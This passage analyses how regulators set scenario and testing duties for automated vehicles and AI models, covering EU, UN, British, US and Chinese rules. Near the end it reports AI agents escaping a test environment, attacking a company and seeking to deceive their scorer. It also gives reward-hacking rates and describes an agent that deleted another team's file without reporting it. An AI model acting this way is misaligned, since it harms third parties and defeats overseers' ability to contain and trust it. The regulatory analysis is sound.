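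The work is late largely because the experts could not agree. In its *NIA Jahresbericht 2025*, the German standards institute DIN reported that the experts had serious difficulty reaching consensus and concluded that they would miss the Commission's deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)).

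The draft on risk management went out for comment in May 2026. In Germany, the public could respond until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft brings back the word "scenario", which the Commission removed from the law in 2021. It contains a section on identifying hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations, an annex with examples, and a section on test plans. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

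There is good reason not to set a single risk level, since one level could hardly suit both exam marking and emergency calls. Aviation rules could include numerical limits only because they cover one kind of product and draw on long accident records. The drawback of leaving the level open is that two providers of software that ranks emergency calls may follow the same standard, accept very different risks of missing a stroke, and both claim conformity.

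The draft also defines the state of the art as what engineers "currently and generally" accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. That is a lower standard than in EU product liability law, where a producer must take into account the most advanced accessible knowledge. A provider could therefore comply with the Act and still have to compensate someone for a defect that only a recent journal article had described. If the industry generally does a poor job of searching for dangers, the definition gives providers little reason to do better.

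The draft standard on data quality addresses the word "complete" more directly. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data. A metric would let providers and authorities measure the same thing, but they would still need a target, set by the standard or the provider, to judge whether 80 or 99 per cent is enough.

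*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), by the leader of the working group, gives the drafters' outline as of June 2025. The outline has chapters on governance, raw data, labels, release and maintenance, and a last chapter on the use of data sets, especially the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably means that a test recording should not be a near copy of a training recording, such as the same call with different background noise. Davenport writes that the group had set aside the permission to process sensitive data, which was then still in Article 10, partly because its members did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". They face a similar difficulty with "to the best extent possible".

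Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published a catalogue of quality measures for training data, including completeness (heise online's *Data quality*). For test data, DIN, the German standards body, issued a 34-page specification in June 2026, DIN SPEC 92007. In its plan for the project, DIN (2025) aimed to turn the AI Act's requirements into practical ones. It wrote that test sets must resemble the expected inputs in structure, contain enough rare cases, and stay largely secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

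The contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) follows Article 10(3) closely. The specification covers the operational domain, foreseeable operating conditions, and edge and corner cases (a corner case combines several extreme conditions), so a provider who follows it has to consider improbable situations as well as likely ones. It then covers relevance, representativeness, freedom from errors and completeness. The section on representativeness and the joint section on errors and completeness each include a part on assessment. The specification also covers keeping test data separate from system development, which the Act requires only in general terms by calling for an independent evaluation.

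"Enough", applied to rare cases, is no more exact than "sufficiently representative", and a document for AI in general can hardly name a number that suits every system. The document also has limited legal weight. Unlike a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal, it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. A temporary consortium wrote it, including the research organisation Fraunhofer, Germany's national metrology institute and the testing company TÜV SÜD, and the plan did not include public comment on a draft. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's public description, the document also excludes test data for systems that can affect the safety and health of employees at work, such as warehouse robots.

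## Scenario duties for automated vehicles

Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act don't apply directly to cars and buses, but vehicle regulators have written much more detailed scenario rules. These rules name particular events, such as another car cutting in, and set speeds and distances for them. Regulators also have to decide what a manufacturer must do about dangerous events that the rules don't list.

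### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

On 24 June 2020, ten days after the consultation on the Commission's White Paper closed, a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on motorways and similar roads until they prompt the driver to take over. The regulation first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. It entered into force in January 2021, and a United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties.

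The automated driving system must not, while active, cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An earlier wording was "rationally foreseeable and preventable". Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, explained this earlier wording by dividing all possible scenarios in the operational domain into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, with accident data as one source of foreseeable scenarios.

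"Foreseeable" has much the same effect as Germany's "recognisable", but "preventable" sets a different limit from "realistic". A manufacturer is responsible for a preventable collision that happens once in ten years, if somebody could have foreseen it, but not for a collision that no good driver could have avoided, even if such collisions happen every week.

The regulation's guidance uses a model of an attentive driver to decide which collisions are preventable. If that driver would have avoided a collision in the automated car's place, the system must avoid it too. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two such models for three types of motorway event.

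In the original model, the driver notices another car cutting in once that car's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes need another 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car by about 7.6 metres per second every second. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 30 km/h, the gap between them closes at 8.33 metres per second.

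| Stage | Time | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | 16.5 m |

The collision is preventable if the gap is 20 metres when the driver notices the lane change, but at 12 metres the imaginary driver would crash, so the collision counts as unpreventable under the model. A 12-metre gap can easily occur. At 60 km/h the system has to stay only 26.7 metres behind the car ahead, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site, and a car that moves into the middle of that space leaves about 12 metres.

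The limit depends on the model's figures. If the driver needed 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75 to start braking, the limit would fall from 16.5 metres to about 14.5. By choosing a reaction time, regulators therefore decide which crashes a manufacturer has to prevent. The second model, which the UN forum added in 2022, assumes a driver who anticipates the danger and brakes gently beforehand.

In September 2020, a few months after the German government replied to the White Paper, a German expert presented a proposal on lane keeping systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rulemaking, it added a list of further scenarios that such a system could meet. For each one, the manufacturer would explain either why its system will not need to handle it or how the system will behave, so nobody would have to decide in advance which scenarios are realistic.

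### The EU's minimum catalogue

Regulation No. 157 is written for vehicles with a driver available to take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves without such a driver in predefined areas, on fixed routes or while parking. It divides scenarios into three classes. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical encounters with other traffic. Failure scenarios involve a broken component. Critical scenarios require an emergency response, and they include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence" as well as situations that the technology handles poorly, such as low sun shining into a camera.

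A manufacturer therefore can't leave out a scenario merely because it is rare. But the vehicle only has to cope with "all reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its operational domain. "Unexpected" and "foreseeable" are compatible if the first describes when an event happens and the second describes the type of event. For example, an engineer can foresee that loads sometimes fall off lorries without knowing when one will.

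The duty also concerns how the vehicle behaves, whereas the Commission's 2020 sentence concerned the contents of the training data. If the vehicle hits the falling mattress in a test, the manufacturer has not complied, however complete its list of tests.

The minimum catalogue includes lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and exits, toll stations and parking. A manufacturer must use every entry relevant to its operational domain. Some entries contain exact figures. In towns and on country roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A manufacturer may depart from the catalogue's figures if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no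 unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in use.

For cut-ins, the catalogue uses the vehicle's abilities rather than a human driver's. It assumes that an automated vehicle takes 0.1 seconds to start braking, then 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and can then slow by 6 metres per second every second. The vehicle must avoid a collision if, when the other car is 30 centimetres into the lane, more than *v*/12 + 0.25 seconds would remain before impact at unchanged speeds, where *v* is the speed difference in metres per second. At a difference of 30 km/h, the threshold is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under 8 metres.

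The EU rule is stricter than the human model. Suppose the other car is 1.9 metres wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and moves sideways at one metre per second. It is 30 centimetres inside the automated vehicle's lane about 0.7 seconds after the imaginary driver notices it, and the gap shrinks by about 6 metres in that time. The human model's limit of 16.5 metres therefore corresponds to about 10.5 metres at the later moment. If the gap is 9 metres at that moment, the imaginary driver would crash, but the EU rule requires the automated vehicle to avoid the collision. The main text of Regulation No. 157 contains a similar formula, so the human model is not its only standard for cut-ins either.

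### Scenarios the manufacturer has to add

The manufacturer has to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the vehicle's operational domain that the catalogue does not cover. The European Commission describes two ways to find them. Engineers can search records of real traffic (the data-based approach), or experts can look for hazards systematically (the knowledge-based approach), for example with STPA, which starts from the vehicle's own actions.

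The regulation's examples include pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, which Uber had not designed for before the fatal crash in Tempe. If a vehicle relies on remote staff, the scenarios must also include failures of that support, like the overload during San Francisco's power cut.

The manufacturer then has to choose values for each scenario and support them with evidence, such as measurements or accident research. For critical scenarios, the values should be reasonably foreseeable but not limited to those already recorded in databases. If the fastest electric scooter in its records travelled at 45 km/h, the manufacturer may therefore have to test one at 55 km/h. This goes further than reading "realistic" to cover only dangers for which there is already evidence.

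A footnote gives an indicative criterion for the system as a whole of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It "could be considered" for vehicles entering the market, but a manufacturer may use another measure that shows an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. By the rule of three, showing through driving alone that a system meets the 10⁻⁷ criterion would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 buses, each running ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to complete those hours.

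The manufacturer must show that the system doesn't increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so a low overall risk does not excuse a dangerous weakness in one scenario. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's argument through spot checks and tests. It may also look at how much the tests cover and set minimum thresholds, which the regulation does not specify.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the three classes, the duty to add scenarios or the footnote. It added requirements for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid "all collisions" with road users and obstacles in its path, even those a good driver could not have avoided.

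This strict duty of result is more reasonable than it looks because the manufacturer can reduce the car's speed. A car needs nearly 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only about half a metre from 5 km/h, based on the braking figures in the cut-in rule. Even at low speed, someone could step in front of the car at the last moment, so a careful manufacturer might still breach the duty.

The tests for valet parking include placing the "smallest relevant object" in eight positions, for example behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If the manufacturer chooses a standing six-year-old, the listed tests won't cover a crawling infant. The approval authority can demand further scenarios, and under the older catalogue, children and prams in parking facilities should get special attention,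 but someone at the authority has to notice the gap.

### Reducing the unknown dangers

Vehicle developers can use ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, to address dangers that nobody has thought of. It covers harm that occurs without a component failing, for example because the software mistakes a reflection for a person or because people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. The EU regulation covers the same dangers under "operational safety".

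The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives invented examples for a driverless bus.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the bus stops | Low sun hides a red light from the camera |
| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a bear costume; nobody has tested this, but the bus would stop | A glass bus shelter reflects a cyclist, and the bus would swerve into the next lane |

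For a known hazardous scenario, the developer changes the design or narrows the operational domain, then tests the bus again. A second camera at a different angle might solve the low-sun problem. The developer can search for unknown hazardous scenarios by analysing the system for weaknesses, varying simulated scenes at random and driving for long periods on many kinds of road. When the bus first swerves at a glass shelter during a trial, the scenario becomes known and the engineers can correct the fault. A good search therefore lengthens the list of known hazards for a while, so a regulator who treats a long list as a sign of poor work will discourage developers from searching.

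The developer can put an upper bound on how often unknown scenarios occur, even though it can't count them. It sets an acceptable level of harm and works out how much driving without a newly discovered hazard would be enough evidence that the vehicle meets it. Suppose the bus developer adopts the EU's figure of one death in ten million hours, and accident data suggest that one in 100 dangerous swerves kills someone. The bus may then swerve dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a dangerous swerve would give 95 per cent confidence that the bus meets this limit, and 100 buses running ten hours a day could drive those hours in 300 days.

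The calculation makes an otherwise impossible test feasible, but its result depends heavily on the assumed share of swerves that are fatal. If one in ten kills someone, the same 300,000 hours support a limit no lower than one death per million hours. The rule of three still requires representative routes and unchanged software.

Finally, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitors for new hazards after release. ISO 21448 doesn't set a single acceptable level of risk for all vehicles, so a regulator that lets developers cite the standard still has to examine each developer's criterion for acceptable risk.

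### The UN global regulation

On 24 June 2026, six years after adopting Regulation No. 157, the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported two votes on identical rules. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and approved the rules unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added them to a 1998 agreement.

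Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides for itself whether to turn the text into national law, as Covington lawyers explain in the Inside Global Tech post *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the version under the 1958 Agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's 62 parties of it on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and they have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties (at least 13) object.

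According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft regulation's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the accompanying draft guidance, which covers nominal, critical and failure situations, much like the EU's three classes. Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to ensure it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

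The rules leave more to manufacturers than Regulation No. 157 does, including the definition of the competent driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers should explain how they define and apply this standard. They may use a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour or both, with no presumption that one approach is better. This flexibility is useful for vehicles that operate in very different places. But two manufacturers that assumed reaction times of 0.75 and 1.5 seconds would disagree about which collisions are preventable.

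### Safety cases and monitoring

Instead of prescribing fixed test procedures, the global rules require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a general claim and divides it into smaller ones that someone can check. For example, the manufacturer of a driverless bus might claim that its bus is as safe as a competent driver's at pedestrian crossings in the dark. To support this, it would have to show that:

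- its list of crossing scenarios came from a thorough search,
- the bus passed the tests drawn from that list,
- the simulator used for most of those tests predicts what happens on a real track, and
- dangerous events outside the list are rare enough.

The structure of a safety case helps an assessor find its weakest part. If the simulator has never reproduced headlights on wet asphalt, 100,000 successful simulated crossings are weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform on rainy nights. A full-coverage duty only requires checking whether a scenario is missing, whereas a safety case must also explain why the list of scenarios is good enough and why the test results are credible.

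A safety case can still be poor. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A manufacturer that writes a safety case to sell a vehicle also has a reason to look for evidence that the vehicle is safe, so the assessor should try to disprove the claims.

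Monitoring after release is a further check. UN News reported that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their systems perform, and that the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Suppose the bus manufacturer's safety case claims at most one near miss with a cyclist per 100,000 hours, and the fleet has five in its first 100,000. If the claim were true, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4 per cent. The authority could then require the manufacturer to revise the claim, and perhaps to restrict the buses, before anyone is hurt. This check works only if the claim contains a number and the buses detect their own near misses.

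### The British standard

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same human standard for Great Britain. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already apply this idea to the offence of careless driving, which a person commits by driving less well than a competent and careful driver would. The EU regulation compares the risk from automated vehicles with that from manually driven vehicles in similar services. Manufacturers should consider data on careful drivers when they set their criteria, but careful drivers are not the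 only benchmark.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it finds that the vehicle can drive itself to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act lists no scenarios and leaves the details to the statement and later regulations. It also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform.

Ministers are implementing the Act in stages. In June 2025 they brought forward the planned start of small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026, and scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027. That summer they collected evidence on what the safety principles should contain, and in December they asked for views on the wider regulatory framework. A British manufacturer can therefore know what kind of driver its vehicle must match long before it knows which scenarios it must use to show that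 it does.

| Rule | Benchmark | Choice of scenarios | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Attentive driver with fixed reaction times, plus formulas for the vehicle | Mostly the regulation | In force since 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manually driven vehicles in similar services | Minimum catalogue, plus the manufacturer's additions | In force since 2022, amended in 2026 |
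| UN Regulation No. 185 | Competent and careful driver, as the manufacturer defines it | The manufacturer, subject to audit | Expected to enter into force in January 2027 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers | Left to later rules | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |

### Mistakes that people don't make

Critics object that human benchmarks overlook failures specific to machines. The imaginary driver in the cut-in model always recognises the other car as a car, and can fail only by reacting too late or braking too weakly. An automated system may react in a tenth of a second and still mistake a silver tanker for open sky. If every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, they may all make that error on the same day.

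A good average can hide such failures. Suppose human drivers hit 30 stationary vehicles over some distance, one of them a fire engine, while driverless cars hit 18 over the same distance, 15 of them fire engines. The driverless cars have 40 per cent fewer collisions overall but are 15 times as dangerous to fire crews. Philip Koopman, who warned about heavy tails on the road, has argued that doing better than human drivers on average is not enough to call a vehicle safe.

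The EU regulation requires more than meeting the human benchmark. It has a separate class for component failures and requires an analysis of what the technology does badly. It also compares the risk in each safety-relevant scenario, which should reveal the problem with fire engines if the manufacturer divides the scenarios finely enough. If the scenario is "stationary vehicle ahead", the cars pass, with 18 collisions against a human benchmark of 30. If it is "fire engine at the roadside", they fail, with 15 against one. An authority that wants to find machine-specific failures therefore has to ask for categories based on what confuses cameras and software as well as on what causes human drivers to crash.

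### Designing for the test

With a published catalogue, engineers also know exactly which scenarios their vehicle has to pass. If the rule requires a car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, a manufacturer may perfect that case and neglect a child who runs at 10 km/h. Car makers have done something similar with crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing crashes in which the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and many manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating for the driver's side, and only one protected the passenger equally well.

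The example also shows the value of a catalogue, because drivers were better protected than before. Regulators can reduce the neglect of situations outside the catalogue by adding tests that the manufacturer can't predict. The EU regulation lets the approval authority check any performance requirement with its own tests, and the duty to add scenarios means that passing the catalogue's tests is not enough.

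The European Commission proposed in April 2026 that assessors under the UN regulation choose confirmatory tests to suit the system, its operational domain and the scenarios in its safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This makes the tests harder to predict, but an assessor who relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case may miss the same dangers the manufacturer missed. Scenarios from other companies would help. Balcombe suggested in 2020 that manufacturers begin with their own databases and that regulators merge them once they have more experience. An assessor could then test one company's bus on a danger that a competitor discovered.

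Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, makes a more fundamental criticism of the EU regulation. Authorities can't fully verify an automated vehicle in a laboratory, so they rely on road tests and on surveillance after the sale. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. Type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicles reach the market.

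The description is accurate, and it also fits the global rules. In October 2026, before Regulation No. 185 entered into force, the United Kingdom submitted a list of issues for the next phase of work, which GlobalAutoRegs records as planned for 2026 to 2028. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the regulations a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

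Whether this is a reason to reject the approach depends on the alternative. No regulator can get evidence about very rare accidents before approval, as the record of driverless taxis showed. But pedestrians in the path of a driverless bus, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to take the risk. Limiting the number of vehicles reduces how many people an undiscovered fault can injure. The EU's small-series scheme caps registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of vehicle. The European Commission has begun to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, where cars move slowly enough to stop within a short distance.

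## General-purpose models, whose uses have no fixed limits

The manufacturer of a driverless bus can list the junctions, weather and traffic on its routes, but the provider of a large language model has no such list. The same model may summarise a patient's notes, help a farmer mix pesticides and delete files from a company's server, although its provider planned for none of these tasks in particular. EU law calls such a model a general-purpose AI model. Because no operational domain limits the scenarios it may face, nobody can say what share of them the training data or the tests cover.

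### Unlimited tasks and few accident records

The provider could try to set a domain of permitted uses in its terms of use, much as a mower's manual can forbid evening mowing. But if it banned medical questions, people would still ask them, and the provider would need a filter that recognises them in every language, even when the wording hides the subject. Other companies also build products on the model. If one of them sells software that ranks emergency calls, Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act will apply to that software. But the software's maker normally can't inspect the model's training data, and the model's provider may not know that the software exists.

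It is also hard to judge which dangers are realistic. For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock could start from the known death rate of human drivers. No comparable figure exists for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 user reports, 121 of them rated severe. These reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them.

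Neither collection gives the number of tasks that agents carried out, so the rate of severe cases can't be calculated from either. If the 121 severe cases came from 10 million tasks, about one task in 83,000 went badly wrong. If they came from 10 billion, it was about one in 83 million. A regulator can't apply aviation's probability limits to a rate that uncertain.

Past incidents may also be a poor guide to the next one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. An engineer could have foreseen an escape or an attempt to cheat, but probably not this combination.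 The test itself was the dangerous situation, so requiring more tests can add to the danger unless the rules also cover how developers contain the tests.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil these duties. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. The drafters assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

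Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they must show another adequate way of complying. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act's duties apply to new models from August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines from August 2026, up to the same general maximum as for high-risk systems.

The Code combines a fixed list with a search. Every signatory must examine four risks:

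- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
- loss of human control over a model,
- large-scale cyberattacks, and
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking into account incidents and near misses. For each risk it finds, it must write "appropriate systemic risk scenarios". The Code lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both the number and the detail are "appropriate".

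Testing must include an "open-ended" part, which looks for unexpected behaviour instead of checking a list. Testers also have to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could plausibly give the model extra tools or retrain it, the testers should do so too. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the provider searched properly and found nobody qualified.

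The provider decides in advance which levels of capability would be too dangerous, adds a safety margin, and may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Its report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this conclusion would no longer hold. A provider might write that its argument assumes the model can't send money without a person's approval. These stated conditions are the closest thing in the Code to an operational domain, because anyone who lets the model send money without approval can see that the safety argument no longer applies.

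CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. The Code's main gap is ordinary harm, because it covers only systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. A model that tells one parent the wrong dose of a painkiller doesn't meet that definition, even though the child may die. The provider also chooses the scenarios, the capability levels and the margin, so two careful companies may reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

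### California and New York

California's law begins with the size of the disaster. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, the risk must be that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to very large damage. The statute sets the damage at more than $1 billion and requires a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

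- gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the death toll alongside these three kinds of conduct as if any one of the four were enough, but the statute requires both the conduct and large-scale harm.

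"Foreseeable and material" is close to Germany's "recognisable and realistic". The statute doesn't set a minimum probability for "material", so a court could treat a remote chance of an enormous disaster as material, much as aviation rules use a lower probability threshold when the harm is greater.

The duties are mostly about openness. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the largest developers must publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. They must also follow their framework. The law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, prescribes no test, scenario or pass mark. A developer that promises to run 500 specific tests breaks the law if it runs only 400, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break.

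New York's legislature originally wanted to go further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection resembles Keidanren's complaint about the Commission's wording in 2020. A company can't easily tell which risks are unreasonable, although courts have applied similar wording for decades in cases about barges and cricket grounds.

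New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One difference that could matter for testing is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, which it might use to specify what an adequate assessment contains.

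Both laws miss harm that is spread across many separate incidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 500 separate conversations and 500 people are seriously injured, there may be no single incident with more than 50 victims. Dangers that nobody could foresee also fall outside the definition, although incident reports may reveal them later.

### China's question banks

China sets exact numbers in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which lists 31 risks and sets out how companies should test for them. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a February 2024 document with much the same figures. It is formally only a recommendation, but it supports the registration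 and assessment of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to offer a public chatbot has good reason to follow it.

| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about all 31 risks | 2,000 questions in the bank; 1,000 drawn for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 drawn | Refuses at least 95% |
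| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank, 300 drawn | Refuses at most 5% |
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

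A company can tell whether it has complied, which was the main thing missing from "all relevant scenarios". Without the third row, a model could pass the first two by refusing every question.

However, the 90 per cent mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass despite serious gaps. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If the bank has 50 questions about ethnic hatred, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that fails all 25 and nothing else scores 97.5 per cent. It could fail every question on three such risks and still pass with about 92.5 per cent. The company also builds the bank, so it can choose easy questions, although it must update them at least once a month.

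Of the 31 risks listed in the Chinese standards, eight concern "socialist core values" and nine concern discrimination. None specifically covers weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, though a catch-all for illegal content could cover instructions for a weapon. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* links the standards to the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and expresses doubt about how closely companies in a hurry will follow them. The question banks test only what a model writes, so an agent that gives polite, lawful answers and then deletes the wrong files could pass.

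Applying the three approaches to the same dangers shows how differently they select them.

| Danger | EU Code | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a biological weapon | Named risk, with mandatory tests | Covered; the developer chooses the tests | Possibly, under illegal content |
| Wrong doses for many patients, one at a time | Only if the provider finds a systemic risk | Not without a single large incident | Inaccurate medical content is listed |
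| Abuse of an ethnic group | Only if the provider finds a systemic risk | Not covered | At least 50 questions |
| A danger nobody has thought of | Open-ended testing may find it | Only through later incident reports | Only after someone adds a question |

The Chinese list comes closest to a duty of result, but it protects people only against the dangers its drafters chose to include. The Code is the most likely to lead providers to uncover new dangers, but an authority will struggle to prove that a provider's search was too weak.

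### What 25 scenarios can tell a regulator

All of these approaches rely on tests, and a recent set of results shows how to interpret them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy whoever or whatever scores a task instead of doing it properly. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 per cent. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

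The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too wide to be due to chance. A regulator can conclude that developers can make models that rarely cheat on tasks like these, and ask developers whose models cheat often why they do. Each case of cheating also proves that the failure can occur. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't easily train their models to pass.

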